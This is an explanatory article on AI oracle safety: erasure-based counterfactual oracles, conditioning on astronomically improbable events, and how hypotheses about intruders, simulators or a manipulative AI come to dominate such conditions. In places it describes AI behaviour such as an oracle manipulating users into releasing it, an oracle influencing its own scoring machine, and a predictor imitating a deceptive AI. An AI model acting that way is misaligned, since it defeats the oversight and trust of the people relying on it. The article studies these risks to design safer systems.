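# How an AI oracle should answer questions conditioned on astronomically improbable events

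## Oracles, erased answers and conditional probability

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. It cannot move money or operate machinery, so it can affect the world only through people who read its answers. Researchers proposed this restriction as a way to get useful work from a very capable system while limiting what it can do, and they are still developing the idea. For example, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts events but has no stake in what its predictions cause.

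Some oracle designs rely on counterfactual queries, in which a person asks what would be true if an event they expect not to happen did happen. The standard way to handle this in probability theory is to condition on the event. This works well for most events, but when the event almost never happens, it is much less clear what the answer means.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose an investor asks an oracle for next year's value of some quantity F, such as a company's share price. If people trade on the answer, the answer becomes one of the causes of F. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence and the company fails, possibly only because of the prediction. The prediction was correct,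 so a training process that rewards correct answers would reward it.

Scholars have argued since 1928 about forecasts that can affect their own outcomes, according to a short history in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026). Sometimes any of several answers would be correct if announced. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Either 0.1 or 0.9 would become the true probability if the oracle announced it, so accuracy alone cannot settle which number it should give.

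In other cases, no answer is right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised Covid-19 example in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to few infections, and a forecast at or below one half leads to many.

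The safety worry is that an oracle rewarded for accuracy, when it has a choice of answers, will choose one that makes the world more predictable, because that earns more reward than leaving the world alone. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that the most predictable worlds may be very bad ones, since ordinary human life is fairly chaotic. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, model a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from confinement, and release brings the highest possible reward. In that case, an oracle that maximises reward will give that answer to any question.

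### Erasing the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to reward the oracle only on occasions when nobody reads what it wrote. A random device decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer. They call this an erasure event, E. The procedure has two branches:

- If E does not happen, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer.
- If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the true value of F is known, and scores the answer against that value.

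A manipulative answer can affect the world in the first branch, but the oracle can be rewarded only in the second, where no one reads the answer. As Everitt and colleagues put it, whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, I_E equals 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a scoring formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports what she really expects. Such rules come from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of the general idea. The simplest example for a numerical forecast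 is the squared error with a minus sign, S(F, o) = −(F − o)².

It takes a few lines to see which answer this reward favours. The expected reward of an answer o is

P(E) × [expected value of S(F, o) given E] + (1 − P(E)) × 0.

The second term is zero for every answer. In the first term, P(E) is a positive number that does not depend on o, so it shrinks the rewards of all answers by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The best answer is therefore the one with the highest expected score given E. Write m for E(F given E), the expected value of F given that the erasure event happens. (The E in front of the bracket means "expected value"; the E inside it is the event.) With the squared error, the expected score given E is

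−(variance of F given E) − (m − o)².

Nobody reads the answer when E happens, so neither m nor the variance depends on o. The oracle can only affect the last term, which reaches its maximum of zero at o = m, so the best answer is E(F given E).

The same calculation shows that without erasure, when people always read the answer, the mean and variance of F both depend on o. An oracle can then raise its score by choosing an answer that lowers the variance, which makes F easier to predict.

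Scores other than the squared error also work. Armstrong and O'Rourke take any strictly convex, differentiable function g and set S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o). The expected score given E is the height, at m, of the tangent to g at o. Tangents to a strictly convex curve lie below it everywhere except where they touch, so the expected score is highest when o equals m.

For the design to work, the automatic system has to measure F correctly and resist manipulation. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the question "will this medical treatment work" produces useful answers only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Users also have to accept the loss of the answer. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer is a forecast for a world in which people read the second oracle's reply, which restores the influence that erasure removed. Rubi and Johannes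 think users would be likely to do this, perhaps by rephrasing the question. They describe a similar problem between two companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast, but it knows that people will read the other one.

Heitzig's more basic objection is that anyone who reads the answer knows it rests on a false supposition, namely that nobody reads it. If F depends on what readers come to believe, E(F given E) describes the wrong world. The objection is fair in the case of the investor, who wants to know what the share price will actually be, but it has less force when the purpose is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions, and for that purpose, what would happen if nobody acted on the forecast is roughly what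 they need to know.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor under development at the research organisation LawZero and draws on Armstrong and O'Rourke for its training. In the original design, the system supposes that its answer is erased. Here it supposes that it gives a particular answer, and estimates how probable event Y would be if it were to output q, even though it may in fact output something else. The paper calls the accurate evaluation of such queries an open problem. A system that is almost certain to output something other than q has to suppose an event that it considers very improbable, so the difficulty can arise without an erasure device.

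### Conditional probability

The expression E(F given E) depends on conditional probabilities, and an example from a kitchen is enough to introduce them. Someone presses the switch and the light does not come on. Suppose that on a given evening the chance of a blown bulb is 4 in 1,000, the chance of a power cut is 1 in 1,000, the two never coincide, and nothing else stops the light from working. Before anyone touches the switch, the probability of a power cut is 0.001. This is the prior probability. The probability after taking the dark kitchen into account is the posterior probability, and the ratio formula gives it:

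P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Here A is the power cut and E is the failure of the light. P(A and E) is 0.001 and P(E) is 0.005, so the posterior probability of a power cut is 0.2. This is two hundred times the prior, and the whole increase comes from dividing by the small value of P(E). Power cuts are still rare, but once the light has failed, the only alternatives are other explanations of the dark kitchen, which are also rare.

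The expected value of F given E is the average of F's possible values, each weighted by its posterior probability. The oracle's forecast therefore depends on how probable each explanation of the erasure is, given that the erasure happened. Bengio and colleagues build their predictor around the same operation on a larger scale. They start with a prior over a vast set of statements, condition it on data, and train a network to approximate the posterior.

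Conditioning on an event, as if learning that it happened, differs from making it happen. Finding a kitchen dark is evidence of a power cut, but someone who unscrews the bulb learns nothing about the power supply from the darkness. Everitt and colleagues state the general rule that, in a causal model, an outside intervention on a variable changes its effects but not its causes.

### Three sizes of improbability

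Each erasure deprives users of an answer they wanted, so a designer has a reason to make erasures rare. By the derivation above, doing so seems to have no downside, since the best answer is E(F given E) for any positive P(E). Whether there really is no downside depends on how small P(E) gets.

If each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being erased, a user who asks ten questions a day loses an answer about once every hundred days. From these erasures, the automatic system gradually collects scores that the oracle can learn from. People can also inspect the scores to see how well the oracle forecasts a world that has not read its answers.

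If an answer is erased only when a hundred fair coins all land heads, the probability of erasure is 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. If users had put a billion questions to the oracle every second since the Big Bang, the chance of at least one erasure so far would be about 1 in 3,000. The ratio formula still applies because the divisor, though tiny, is positive, so E(F given E) still has one definite value. But in practice no erased answer will ever be scored. An oracle that learns only from erasures, as did the small network that Armstrong and O'Rourke trained on the profits of 26 fictional companies, would therefore learn nothing. The oracle has to use its general knowledge of the world to work out what would be true if the hundred coins had all landed heads, and nobody can check the result against a real case.

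The condition has probability exactly zero if the designer leaves out the erasure device and asks the oracle to suppose that nobody reads its answer, when the oracle's model of the world rules this out. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which erasures happen only in a "planning world", a model that the system uses to choose its answer. An event can also have probability zero without being impossible. If a spinner can stop at any angle on a continuous scale, each exact angle has probability zero, yet the spinner stops at one of them.

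The ratio formula fails when P(E) = 0. P(A and E) cannot exceed P(E), so it is also zero, and zero divided by zero has no value. Rewriting the formula as P(A and E) = x × P(E) does not help, because it becomes 0 = x × 0, which is true for every x. The reward formula also fails. Every answer has an expected reward of zero, so the oracle has no reason to prefer one to another.

When E has probability 2^-100, the formula works just as it does for one in a thousand, returning the number with the highest expected reward. But for anyone who wants to test the oracle, the probability might as well be zero. The number also may not be the one the designer had in mind, because very strange explanations for such an improbable event, such as tampering with the device, could outweigh the ordinary one that the coins happened to fall that way. The designer wanted a forecast for the everyday world with one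 answer missing from it. What should the oracle's answer mean when E almost never happens?

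## How bizarre hypotheses take over an improbable condition

Take again the investor who asks an oracle for F, a company's share price a year from now. The oracle answers with E(F given E), and suppose there are only two hypotheses to consider:

- Under the ordinary hypothesis, N, the world and the random device work as everyone thinks. N has a prior probability very close to 1. E happens only by chance, with a small probability q, and the share price will be 100.
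- Under the bizarre hypothesis, B, an intruder controls the device and also plans to ruin the company. B has a prior of 10^-12, or one in a trillion. The intruder sets off an erasure half the time, so P(E given B) = 1/2, and the share price will be 0.

The probability that N is true and E happens is very nearly q. The probability that B is true and E happens is 10^-12 × 1/2, or 5 × 10^-13. The ratio formula divides both numbers by P(E), which cancels when one is compared with the other:

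posterior odds of B to N = 5 × 10^-13 / q.

The oracle's answer is 100 times the posterior probability of N.

| q | Odds of B to N | Share held by B | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 5 × 10^-8 | 0.000005% | 99.999995 |
| 10^-12 | 0.5 | one third | about 67 |
| 2^-100 | about 6 × 10^17 | nearly all | about 0 |

B has the same prior in every row, but as erasures become rarer, chance becomes a worse explanation for an erasure, until an intruder is the better explanation. The oracle is working as designed even in the last row. But the investor sees a forecast of 0 for a company that will almost certainly be worth 100, and she cannot tell from the number what went wrong.

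### The lowest safe probability

A designer can use the same figures to work out how rare erasures can be before B's share of the posterior becomes too large. That share is 5 × 10^-13 / P(E). If the designer will accept a share of up to 1%, P(E) has to be at least 5 × 10^-11, or one in 20 billion. The device could therefore erase the answer when 34 fair coins all land heads, but not when it requires 35. In general, the lowest safe value of P(E) is P(B) × P(E given B), divided by the share the designer will accept.

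*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to get useful work from AI systems that only make predictions, derives a similar floor. In its version, B is the hypothesis that a hostile superintelligent AI already exists and can fake whatever the users condition on, perhaps to supply the text that the system predicts. Such an AI could make E almost certain, so the floor is roughly P(B), or proportionally lower if the AI is less able to bring E about.

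The calculation uses the oracle's probabilities, which the designer may not know. In an example from the same work, a predictor has worked out from its model of international politics that a major nuclear war is far less likely than its users think. Users who condition on such a war could then go below the floor without noticing.

The oracle can also give a senseless answer when B is unlikely given the condition. With B at 1%, the oracle in the example answers 99, which would do little harm. But if the share price under B were a million instead of zero, it would answer 10,099.

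### Two problems with rare events

Researchers were discussing this limit by 2015. In the short post *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) proposed defining a counterfactual by a random event that the AI cannot affect, such as a chaotic process or a recorded result that nobody has revealed yet. The designer makes whatever matters depend on that event. One of his examples was erasing an oracle's answer, the design he later set out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. One outcome of the event can be almost certain, and the counterfactual is then the other outcome.

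Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs, such as sceptical hypotheses, which limits how improbable the event can safely be. He thought it was a more serious problem that the AI's behaviour comes to depend on what people do in extremely improbable cases. He discussed a button that sets off explosives 99.9999% of the time, and an AI that makes its decisions as if the explosives will never go off. That AI is planning for a world in which people press the button and nothing happens. Christiano thought they would probably panic and turn the machine off anyway.

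These problems are easy to confuse because both produce strange answers to questions about rare events. The first is a wrong belief about the cause of E, and the second is odd human behaviour after E. Setting the prior of B to zero isolates the second, because the oracle is then certain that any erasure happened by chance. Suppose that if a hundred coins did land heads, there would be an even chance that alarmed staff would halt the company's business, leaving the share price at 40. The oracle's answer is 70. It is right about the coins, and 70 is the right forecast for a world in which E happens, but the investor wanted a forecast for a normal year.

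The staff in this story may be alarmed because they have done the same calculation as the oracle and concluded that somebody tampered with the device. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a similar case, in which a company asks a predictor to simulate interviews with a chief executive such as Bill Gates and uses the answers to run the business. The simulated Gates might notice how the company uses his answers and conclude that he is in a simulation, and it is unclear what he would do then.

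Making E more likely helps with both problems, since people get used to events that happen often. A method that only removes B from the oracle's beliefs doesn't change the human behaviour.

### Faults, sceptical scenarios and agents

B could be many things, and a designer can do more about some of them than others. The most mundane is a fault. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from cryptography, where a computer checks that a number is prime by running a randomised test many times. A number that is not prime passes each round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes 64 rounds with probability at most 2^-128. But a cosmic ray can flip a single bit of the program in memory, after which the program might accept every number. Using published data on memory errors, Gunn and colleagues estimated the chance of this at 2.6 × 10^-13 over a month,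 more than 2^80 times the calculated risk. Extra rounds of testing cannot bring the real risk below that figure.

A program that simulates a hundred coin tosses could fail in the same way. The probability of an erasure would then be about 2.6 × 10^-13, whatever the designer calculated, and nearly all of it would come from the fault. Better hardware can fix this. With a simple error check on the memory ten times a second, the fault probability that Gunn and colleagues give falls to 2^-108. Chance is then again a more likely cause of a hundred heads than a flipped bit, by a factor of about 250.

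Hardware cannot protect against a mistake in the reasoning behind q. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million. If the catastrophe happened, the argument would be about a thousand times more likely to be flawed than sound. A designer's proof that E has probability 2^-100 could be flawed too, and Ord and colleagues think an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is reasonable even for a simple calculation.

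Many faults do not affect the answer. A flipped bit in the erasure device does not change the share price, so F is still 100, and the oracle will answer 100 even if it is sure that the device has failed. Domination occurs when bizarre hypotheses hold most of the probability once the oracle supposes E, and it distorts the answer only when F differs between the hypotheses. This is why the example has the intruder also plan to ruin the company.

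In a sceptical scenario, the world is very different from how it appears. The oracle might be inside a simulation, or all its records might be false. Such a scenario need not make E more likely. If the simulation contains fair coins, a hundred heads are as improbable inside it as outside, and supposing E leaves the odds of B to N unchanged. The scenario becomes more probable only if it explains the condition. If the designer instead drops the coins and asks the oracle to assume that nobody reads its answer, a simulation that contains the oracle and no people would explain that condition perfectly.

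Sometimes the strange explanation is true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a predictor that receives a very improbable observation may conclude that somebody wrote it as a prompt to extract a counterfactual prediction. It might then predict how the prompt would continue, when the user wanted to know what would happen in the world.

The last possibility is an agent that brings E about to influence the answer. An agent that knows the oracle answers as if a hundred coins had landed heads can ignore every other outcome and concentrate on what happens in that one. Good security might stop an intruder in the building from doing this, but much of the debate is about agents that no security could reach.

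### Simulators who target oracles

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea of using simulations to manipulate an AI's beliefs back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes it as a threat to AI designers. A distant superintelligence could run many copies of an AI, so that the AI's most probable explanation for its observations is that it is one of the copies.

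Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, applies this to an oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilisation and asks the oracle whether, in ten years, its president will approve of how it handled the crisis, first if it goes to war and then if it gives in. By any normal calculation, war would turn out better. But the oracle reasons as follows:

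1. A simulation of one oracle at an important moment is cheap, because it can leave out the rest of the world. There could be millions of simulated moments like this for each real one, so the oracle is probably in a simulation.
2. A natural reason to run such simulations is to influence real oracles that reason in this way. The simulators would show the oracle an approving president if it gave the advice they wanted, and a disapproving one if it did not.
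3. The aliens' values seem more common among civilisations than human values, so the simulators probably favour the aliens.
4. The president is therefore more likely to approve if humanity gives in.

The oracle reports this prediction, and the real humans hand over their territory. The simulators influence the real world only because the oracle expects them to exist.

Matolcsi attributes the problem to two causes. The first is that the oracle and the humans have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation, since a farmer who loses his planet can reasonably doubt that anyone would simulate his life in detail just to mislead an oracle. The second, more important cause is that the humans asked for a probability when they cared about consequences. A decision matters far more in the real world than in a simulation that takes little compute, and a probability alone doesn't reflect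 that difference.

Nothing improbable has to happen in Matolcsi's story, so the simulators need huge numbers of copies to outweigh the real world. An erasure oracle would be a much easier target, because the simulators could make E happen in every copy, while in the ordinary world it happens with probability q. If q is 2^-100, a simulator hypothesis with a prior of 10^-30 would have a posterior probability above one half.

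Several commenters replied to Matolcsi that nobody can know what simulators want, so their influences should cancel out. In the running example, if simulators were equally likely to set the share price at 0 or at 200, the average would still be 100. Matolcsi answered that a superintelligent AI could probably infer something about their values, and that any information is enough for the argument. If the chances were 60% for 0 and 40% for 200, an oracle that was sure it was in a simulation would answer 80. He also thinks all simulators would share the goal of getting humanity to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and serves them.

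Another commenter objected that an oracle like this is defective, because its users want predictions about the real world and it predicts whatever world it is in. Others doubted that training would produce one, since anyone could manipulate such a system with invented threats and promises. Matolcsi agreed that it would not and called the story mostly a thought experiment.

Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky, suggested that an AI that had wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation should learn to stop predicting this. That is a good answer when simulators interfere often, but they could instead interfere only when E happens. Their simulations would then look just like the ordinary world until the hundred coins land heads, so the oracle would have no wrong predictions to learn from. Wei Dai, quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025),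 makes the related point that after interfering in one simulation, the simulators can stop it and start another from a copy in which they have not yet interfered, so their hypothesis loses no weight over time.

The Solomonoff prior is an idealised way of assigning probabilities that favours worlds with short descriptions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) argued that some of those worlds would contain beings, the simulators, with a motive to change our predictions. Wyeth examines a version of this argument and lists what it requires. The simulators' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes and have the computing power to do it, and the people they target have to be able to reason about them. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that it fails in practice.

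That may well be right for ordinary predictions, but a very improbable condition sets a much higher standard. Most of these objections give reasons to think the simulator hypothesis is improbable, but the running example already gives B a prior of only one in a trillion. If q is 2^-100 and P(E given B) is still one half, the oracle would need a prior for B below about 2 × 10^-32 to keep B's share below 1%. None of the objections supports a number that small.

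A designer could set a tiny prior by hand, though Christiano warned that a very confident model of the world causes its own problems. *Pascal's Muggle* describes an extreme case in which a stranger in the street claims to have the powers of a "Matrix Lord". The listener gives this claim such a low prior that she must keep disbelieving him even after he snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky.

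### When the bizarre explanation is right

Anyone who saw a hundred coins all land heads should suspect the coins. Jaynes works through a similar real case in the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* of his probability textbook. In a reported experiment, a woman guessed cards with a one in five chance of being right each time. She was right 9,410 times in 37,100 attempts, where chance would give about 7,420. The gap is almost 26 standard deviations, which rules out luck. A calculation that compares only luck and telepathy makes telepathy practically certain.

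Jaynes adds the possibilities a sensible reader would think of, such as recording errors, a hidden mirror or faked data. He finds each more plausible than telepathy to begin with, and they explain the score just as well. He concludes that the more improbable the results would be by chance, the more strongly they point to deception. This is the same arithmetic as in the running example, and here it gives the right answer.

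Gunn and colleagues find the same pattern in police line-ups. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, then after the first few witnesses pick him out, each further witness who does so makes his guilt less likely, because unanimous agreement increasingly suggests bias.

Yudkowsky asked the same question about simulators. If a distant superintelligence is running a million copies of an AI, the AI's belief that it is probably a copy may not be a mistake, and a method that corrects only mistaken beliefs would not change that belief.

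The investor, however, has not seen a hundred coins land heads and does not expect to. She mentions E only to describe a world in which nobody has read the answer. Asking the question gives her no evidence of an intruder, so B remains as improbable as before. She will use the answer in a world where E almost certainly did not happen and the share price will almost certainly be 100. A security team wanting to know what to suspect if the device ever erased an answer would have good reason to ask for the ordinary conditional probability and to take B seriously.

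Philosophers know this difference from everyday conditionals. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, imagines a woman standing on a high building with no safety net below. Someone says that if she jumped, she would die. She replies that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net. Both remarks seem acceptable because they hold different things fixed. The first keeps the surroundings as they are and adds the jump, while the second changes the surroundings to explain the jump. An oracle that supposes E and concludes that there is an intruder has answered in the second way, but the investor was asking in the first.

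In the notation of the example, the investor wants E(F given E and N), which is 100 however small q is. N means that the world and the device work as people think. She can't just add N to her question, because nobody knows how to express it precisely in terms of the oracle's own model of the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the same obstacle for predictors, whose users can condition only on observations and not on facts about the world. A capable enough intruder or simulator could fake any observation that the investor might add.

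## The view that the condition should be made likely enough

The simplest response to domination is to keep the ratio formula and the oracle's beliefs as they are and make erasures more common. In the running example, the intruder dominates the answer when E has probability 2^-100 but barely affects it when E has probability 10^-5. The designer doesn't need a new theory of probability or have to tell the oracle which hypotheses are bizarre. She only has to keep P(E) above the lowest safe probability, which is about one in 20 billion here.

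If erasures are common, the oracle also has cases to learn from, and staff who have been through many of them are less likely to panic at the next one. Much of the argument for this view comes from Paul Christiano, who worked out a version in which the rare event is a consultation with a human.

### A human who is rarely consulted

Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* is about supervising machines that act on their own, such as a program that buys and sells assets. A person who approves every purchase is slow and expensive. Without supervision, though, a program that buys whatever will be worth more tomorrow might buy something that the authorities then freeze. Christiano proposes a procedure between the two:

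1. Whenever the machine needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that lands heads with a small probability, say 0.001%.
2. If the coin lands heads, the machine gives a human the relevant context and asks for a judgement, which can arrive long after the decision.
3. Whichever way the coin lands, the machine predicts what the human would say if it landed heads, and uses the prediction in its decision.

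The prediction in step 3 is an ordinary conditional prediction, as long as the machine cannot predict how the coin will land. Christiano notes that any useful predictor must be able to make such predictions. A machine that makes a million decisions a day would consult someone about ten times a day, and that person could think about each case for much longer than the machine can wait.

He gives two reasons for keeping the chance of a consultation above zero. The first is to keep the human in practice, since someone consulted once a century may forget how to do the job. He considers this a very weak requirement, because one operator could oversee thousands of machines and still review a few decisions every day. The second is to provide training data. A sophisticated AI could predict a person's judgements from very little direct evidence, just as anyone who hears "Please be careful with those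 boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weaker system might need to consult its overseer regularly to make good predictions.

Neither reason concerns bizarre hypotheses. Christiano even suggests that a good enough predictor might not need the human, and could instead predict what Bob would say if someone had trained him as an overseer. He thinks this would make little difference. But the change replaces an event that happens several times a day with one that the machine may have ruled out. The ratio formula then gives no answer, or one that depends on strange explanations of how Bob came to be trained. Christiano's reply to Armstrong about strange beliefs provides a third reason for keeping the coin.

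### Erasures as training episodes

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano connects the idea to ordinary machine learning. Developers usually collect examples, label them with the right answers, train a system on them and deploy it. This can go wrong if the world changes after training, or if the examples contain patterns that do not hold elsewhere. Under counterfactual oversight, the system answers every question. A random draw then selects a few questions for someone to label, and these become new training data.

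Since the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot behave differently on the questions that people will check. Suppose it gives a bad answer to one question in a hundred and the draw selects one in a thousand. After a million questions, people have checked about 1,000 answers and found about ten bad ones, which gives them a fair estimate of the error rate. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee that the training data and the test data do not noticeably differ. But the guarantee is about frequencies, and if one answer in the million is disastrous, there is only a one in a thousand chance that anyone checks it.

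Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* makes the link to oracles explicit. In supervised learning, a system learns by comparing its outputs with correct answers, and "online" means that it keeps learning while in use. Dai treats what Armstrong calls an erasure as the selection of an episode for training. As in the erasure design, the correct answer has to come from a process that the oracle's output cannot influence. P(E) is then the rate at which episodes are sampled for training, so a designer who sets it at 2^-100 has in effect decided not to train the oracle on erasures.

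An early experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows the principle on a small scale. They invented 26 companies and trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict each company's profit. When an erasure hid the prediction, the profits were fixed numbers from 25 down to 0. When people could read the prediction, it was partly self-fulfilling, and the profit was 70% of the fixed number plus 60% of the prediction. A company that made 6 when the prediction was hidden would make 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6.

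The network learned only from erasures, and its error went to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. This is intended, because the oracle is forecasting the profit in a world where nobody has read the forecast. For a perfectly trained network, the formula gives a mean squared error of about 19 on published predictions if users ask about all companies equally often. An oracle that learned from published predictions could have reached zero error on them. For the company with a fixed profit of 6, it would have had to predict 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

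The experiment tested incentives and couldn't test domination, because the network received only the identity of a company and had no way to represent an intruder or a simulation. The experiment does suggest roughly how many questions it takes to learn from erasures. If the device erases one answer in a thousand, 500 training episodes take half a million questions, and at Christiano's rate of 0.001% they take 50 million.

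Dai also lists problems that random selection leaves unsolved. Two of them are bizarre hypotheses that a higher P(E) cannot remove, because their probability does not come from the rarity of E. The oracle might predict that a hostile agent, such as an unfriendly government, will take control of its training signal and reward answers that serve the agent, or that the people running a simulation will change the signal at some chosen moment. If the oracle assigns a 5% chance to a hostile government controlling the training signal, it will still do so when erasures happen half the time.

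Alex Turner, another researcher, objected in the comments that a capable oracle might influence the scoring system, since it is a physical machine. Dai first replied that a simple comparison with an independently produced label should be hard to hack. Dai later concluded that training would have to produce a system that tries to be accurate while pretending it cannot affect the label, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

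### Ten oracles and one share price

Conditions can still be rare even if every designer makes erasures common. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that a second oracle answering the same question can undo the benefit of erasing the first one's answer. If E1 and E2 are the two erasure events, users want E(F given E1 and E2), but the first oracle's best answer is E(F given E1).

Suppose ten investment firms each have an oracle that forecasts the same share price, and each firm's device independently erases one answer in a thousand. The probability that all ten answers are erased is (10^-3)^10, or 10^-30. This is about as improbable as a hundred heads in a row, even though each designer chose a probability of only one in a thousand.

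A designer can reward her oracle whenever its own answer is erased, which gives it plenty of cases to learn from. But in about 99% of those cases people will have read all nine of the other forecasts, which bring back the influence that erasure was supposed to remove. If she instead rewards it only when all ten answers are erased, it is answering the right question but will never see a case to learn from. Its answer is also worthless in the running example, because if the intruder would set off all ten devices half the time, the odds of B to N are 5 × 10^-13 / 10^-30, or 5 × 10^17. Even four oracles are too many, because the joint probability is then 10^-12 and the intruder's posterior probability is a third.

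The remedy is to have one random event erase all ten answers. The relevant condition then has probability 10^-3, and the odds of B to N fall to 5 × 10^-10. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly use a single erasure event when one oracle answers several questions, and they reward it with the sum of its scores. If the oracles have different owners, the owners must coordinate. One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that unless everyone uses the same random numbers in the same way, the oracles will learn from each other's published forecasts and may make manipulative predictions.

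The shared event also requires a complete list of the oracles whose forecasts could move the price, and a rival may prefer to keep its oracle secret. When the event happens, all ten firms must go without a forecast, and may not ask again, until the price is known, which takes a year in the example. Losing ten forecasts at once could itself disrupt the market, in which case the oracles would correctly forecast a disrupted market.

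A single device is also a more tempting target than ten separate ones, but even if sharing the device made an intruder a thousand times more likely, the odds of B to N would still be only 5 × 10^-7.

### Conditions written in words

The designer of an erasure device chooses how likely the condition is, but someone who uses a language model as a predictor usually can't. She describes a situation by supplying text, perhaps the title and first lines of a research report that does not exist yet, and the model predicts how the text would continue. The condition's probability depends on the world and on the model's representation of it.

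*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the concern that the more impressive a text is, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from two exceptional humans, but by 2022 it most likely came from a computer. Human researchers are very unlikely to publish a full solution to the problem of aligning AI with human intentions within a year. A predictor conditioned on such a solution might therefore conclude that a deceptive AI wrote it to manipulate readers, and would then write what it expects such an AI to write. This could be dangerous even if the predictor is no more intelligent than a person, just as it would be unwise to trust a human researcher doing his best to imitate a hostile superintelligence.

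James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, put this in terms of odds. They assume that a manipulative AI, if it exists, can foresee whatever condition users will set and make it true with a probability of about 1. If the condition has probability x in a world without such an AI, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of manipulation by 1/x. If x is 1/4, odds of 1 to 1,000 become 4 to 1,000.

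From this, Lucassen and Hubinger derive a limit on how improbable a condition can be and still be worth using. Let x be the probability of the condition and M the prior odds of a manipulative AI. After conditioning, the odds that the output is honest are x/M. If users have another plan with odds S of success, the prediction is worth running only when x/M is greater than S, which means x must be greater than M × S. If M is 1 to 1,000 and the alternative has a 50% chance of success, S is 1 and the limit is one in 1,000. If the alternative has only a 10% chance, S is 1/9 and the limit falls to one in 9,000. People with worse alternatives can therefore justify rarer conditions, whereas the lowest safe probability depends on how much error a designer will accept. Lucassen and Hubinger warn that using a plan anywhere near the limit would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

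Users might be able to avoid the update by being unpredictable. In the comments on the post, Adam Jermyn suggested preparing ten conditions that would all serve the purpose and choosing one at random. A manipulative AI would then have to guess which one was chosen, and would have at most a 1/10 chance of satisfying it.

Lucassen replied with an example. Suppose there are four useful conditions, each with a baseline probability of 1/4, and users pick one at random. The conditions have to be mutually exclusive, or the AI could satisfy all four at once. The AI guesses their choice with probability 1/4, which equals the baseline, so there is no update towards manipulation. But four exclusive conditions with probability 1/4 each cover every possibility, so one of them was going to be true anyway, and users would have got the same benefit without conditioning on anything.

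If each condition instead has a baseline of 1/8, the AI still guesses right with probability 1/4, so the update is 1/4 divided by 1/8, or twofold. Users would get the same update by conditioning on "one of these four things happens", which has a probability of 1/2. In general, with k mutually exclusive conditions of probability x each, the update is (1/k)/x = 1/(kx), and kx is the probability that at least one of them is true. Choosing at random is therefore equivalent to using a weaker condition. Jermyn accepted this and concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that achieves their goal. Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomisation, in case it helps in more complicated situations.

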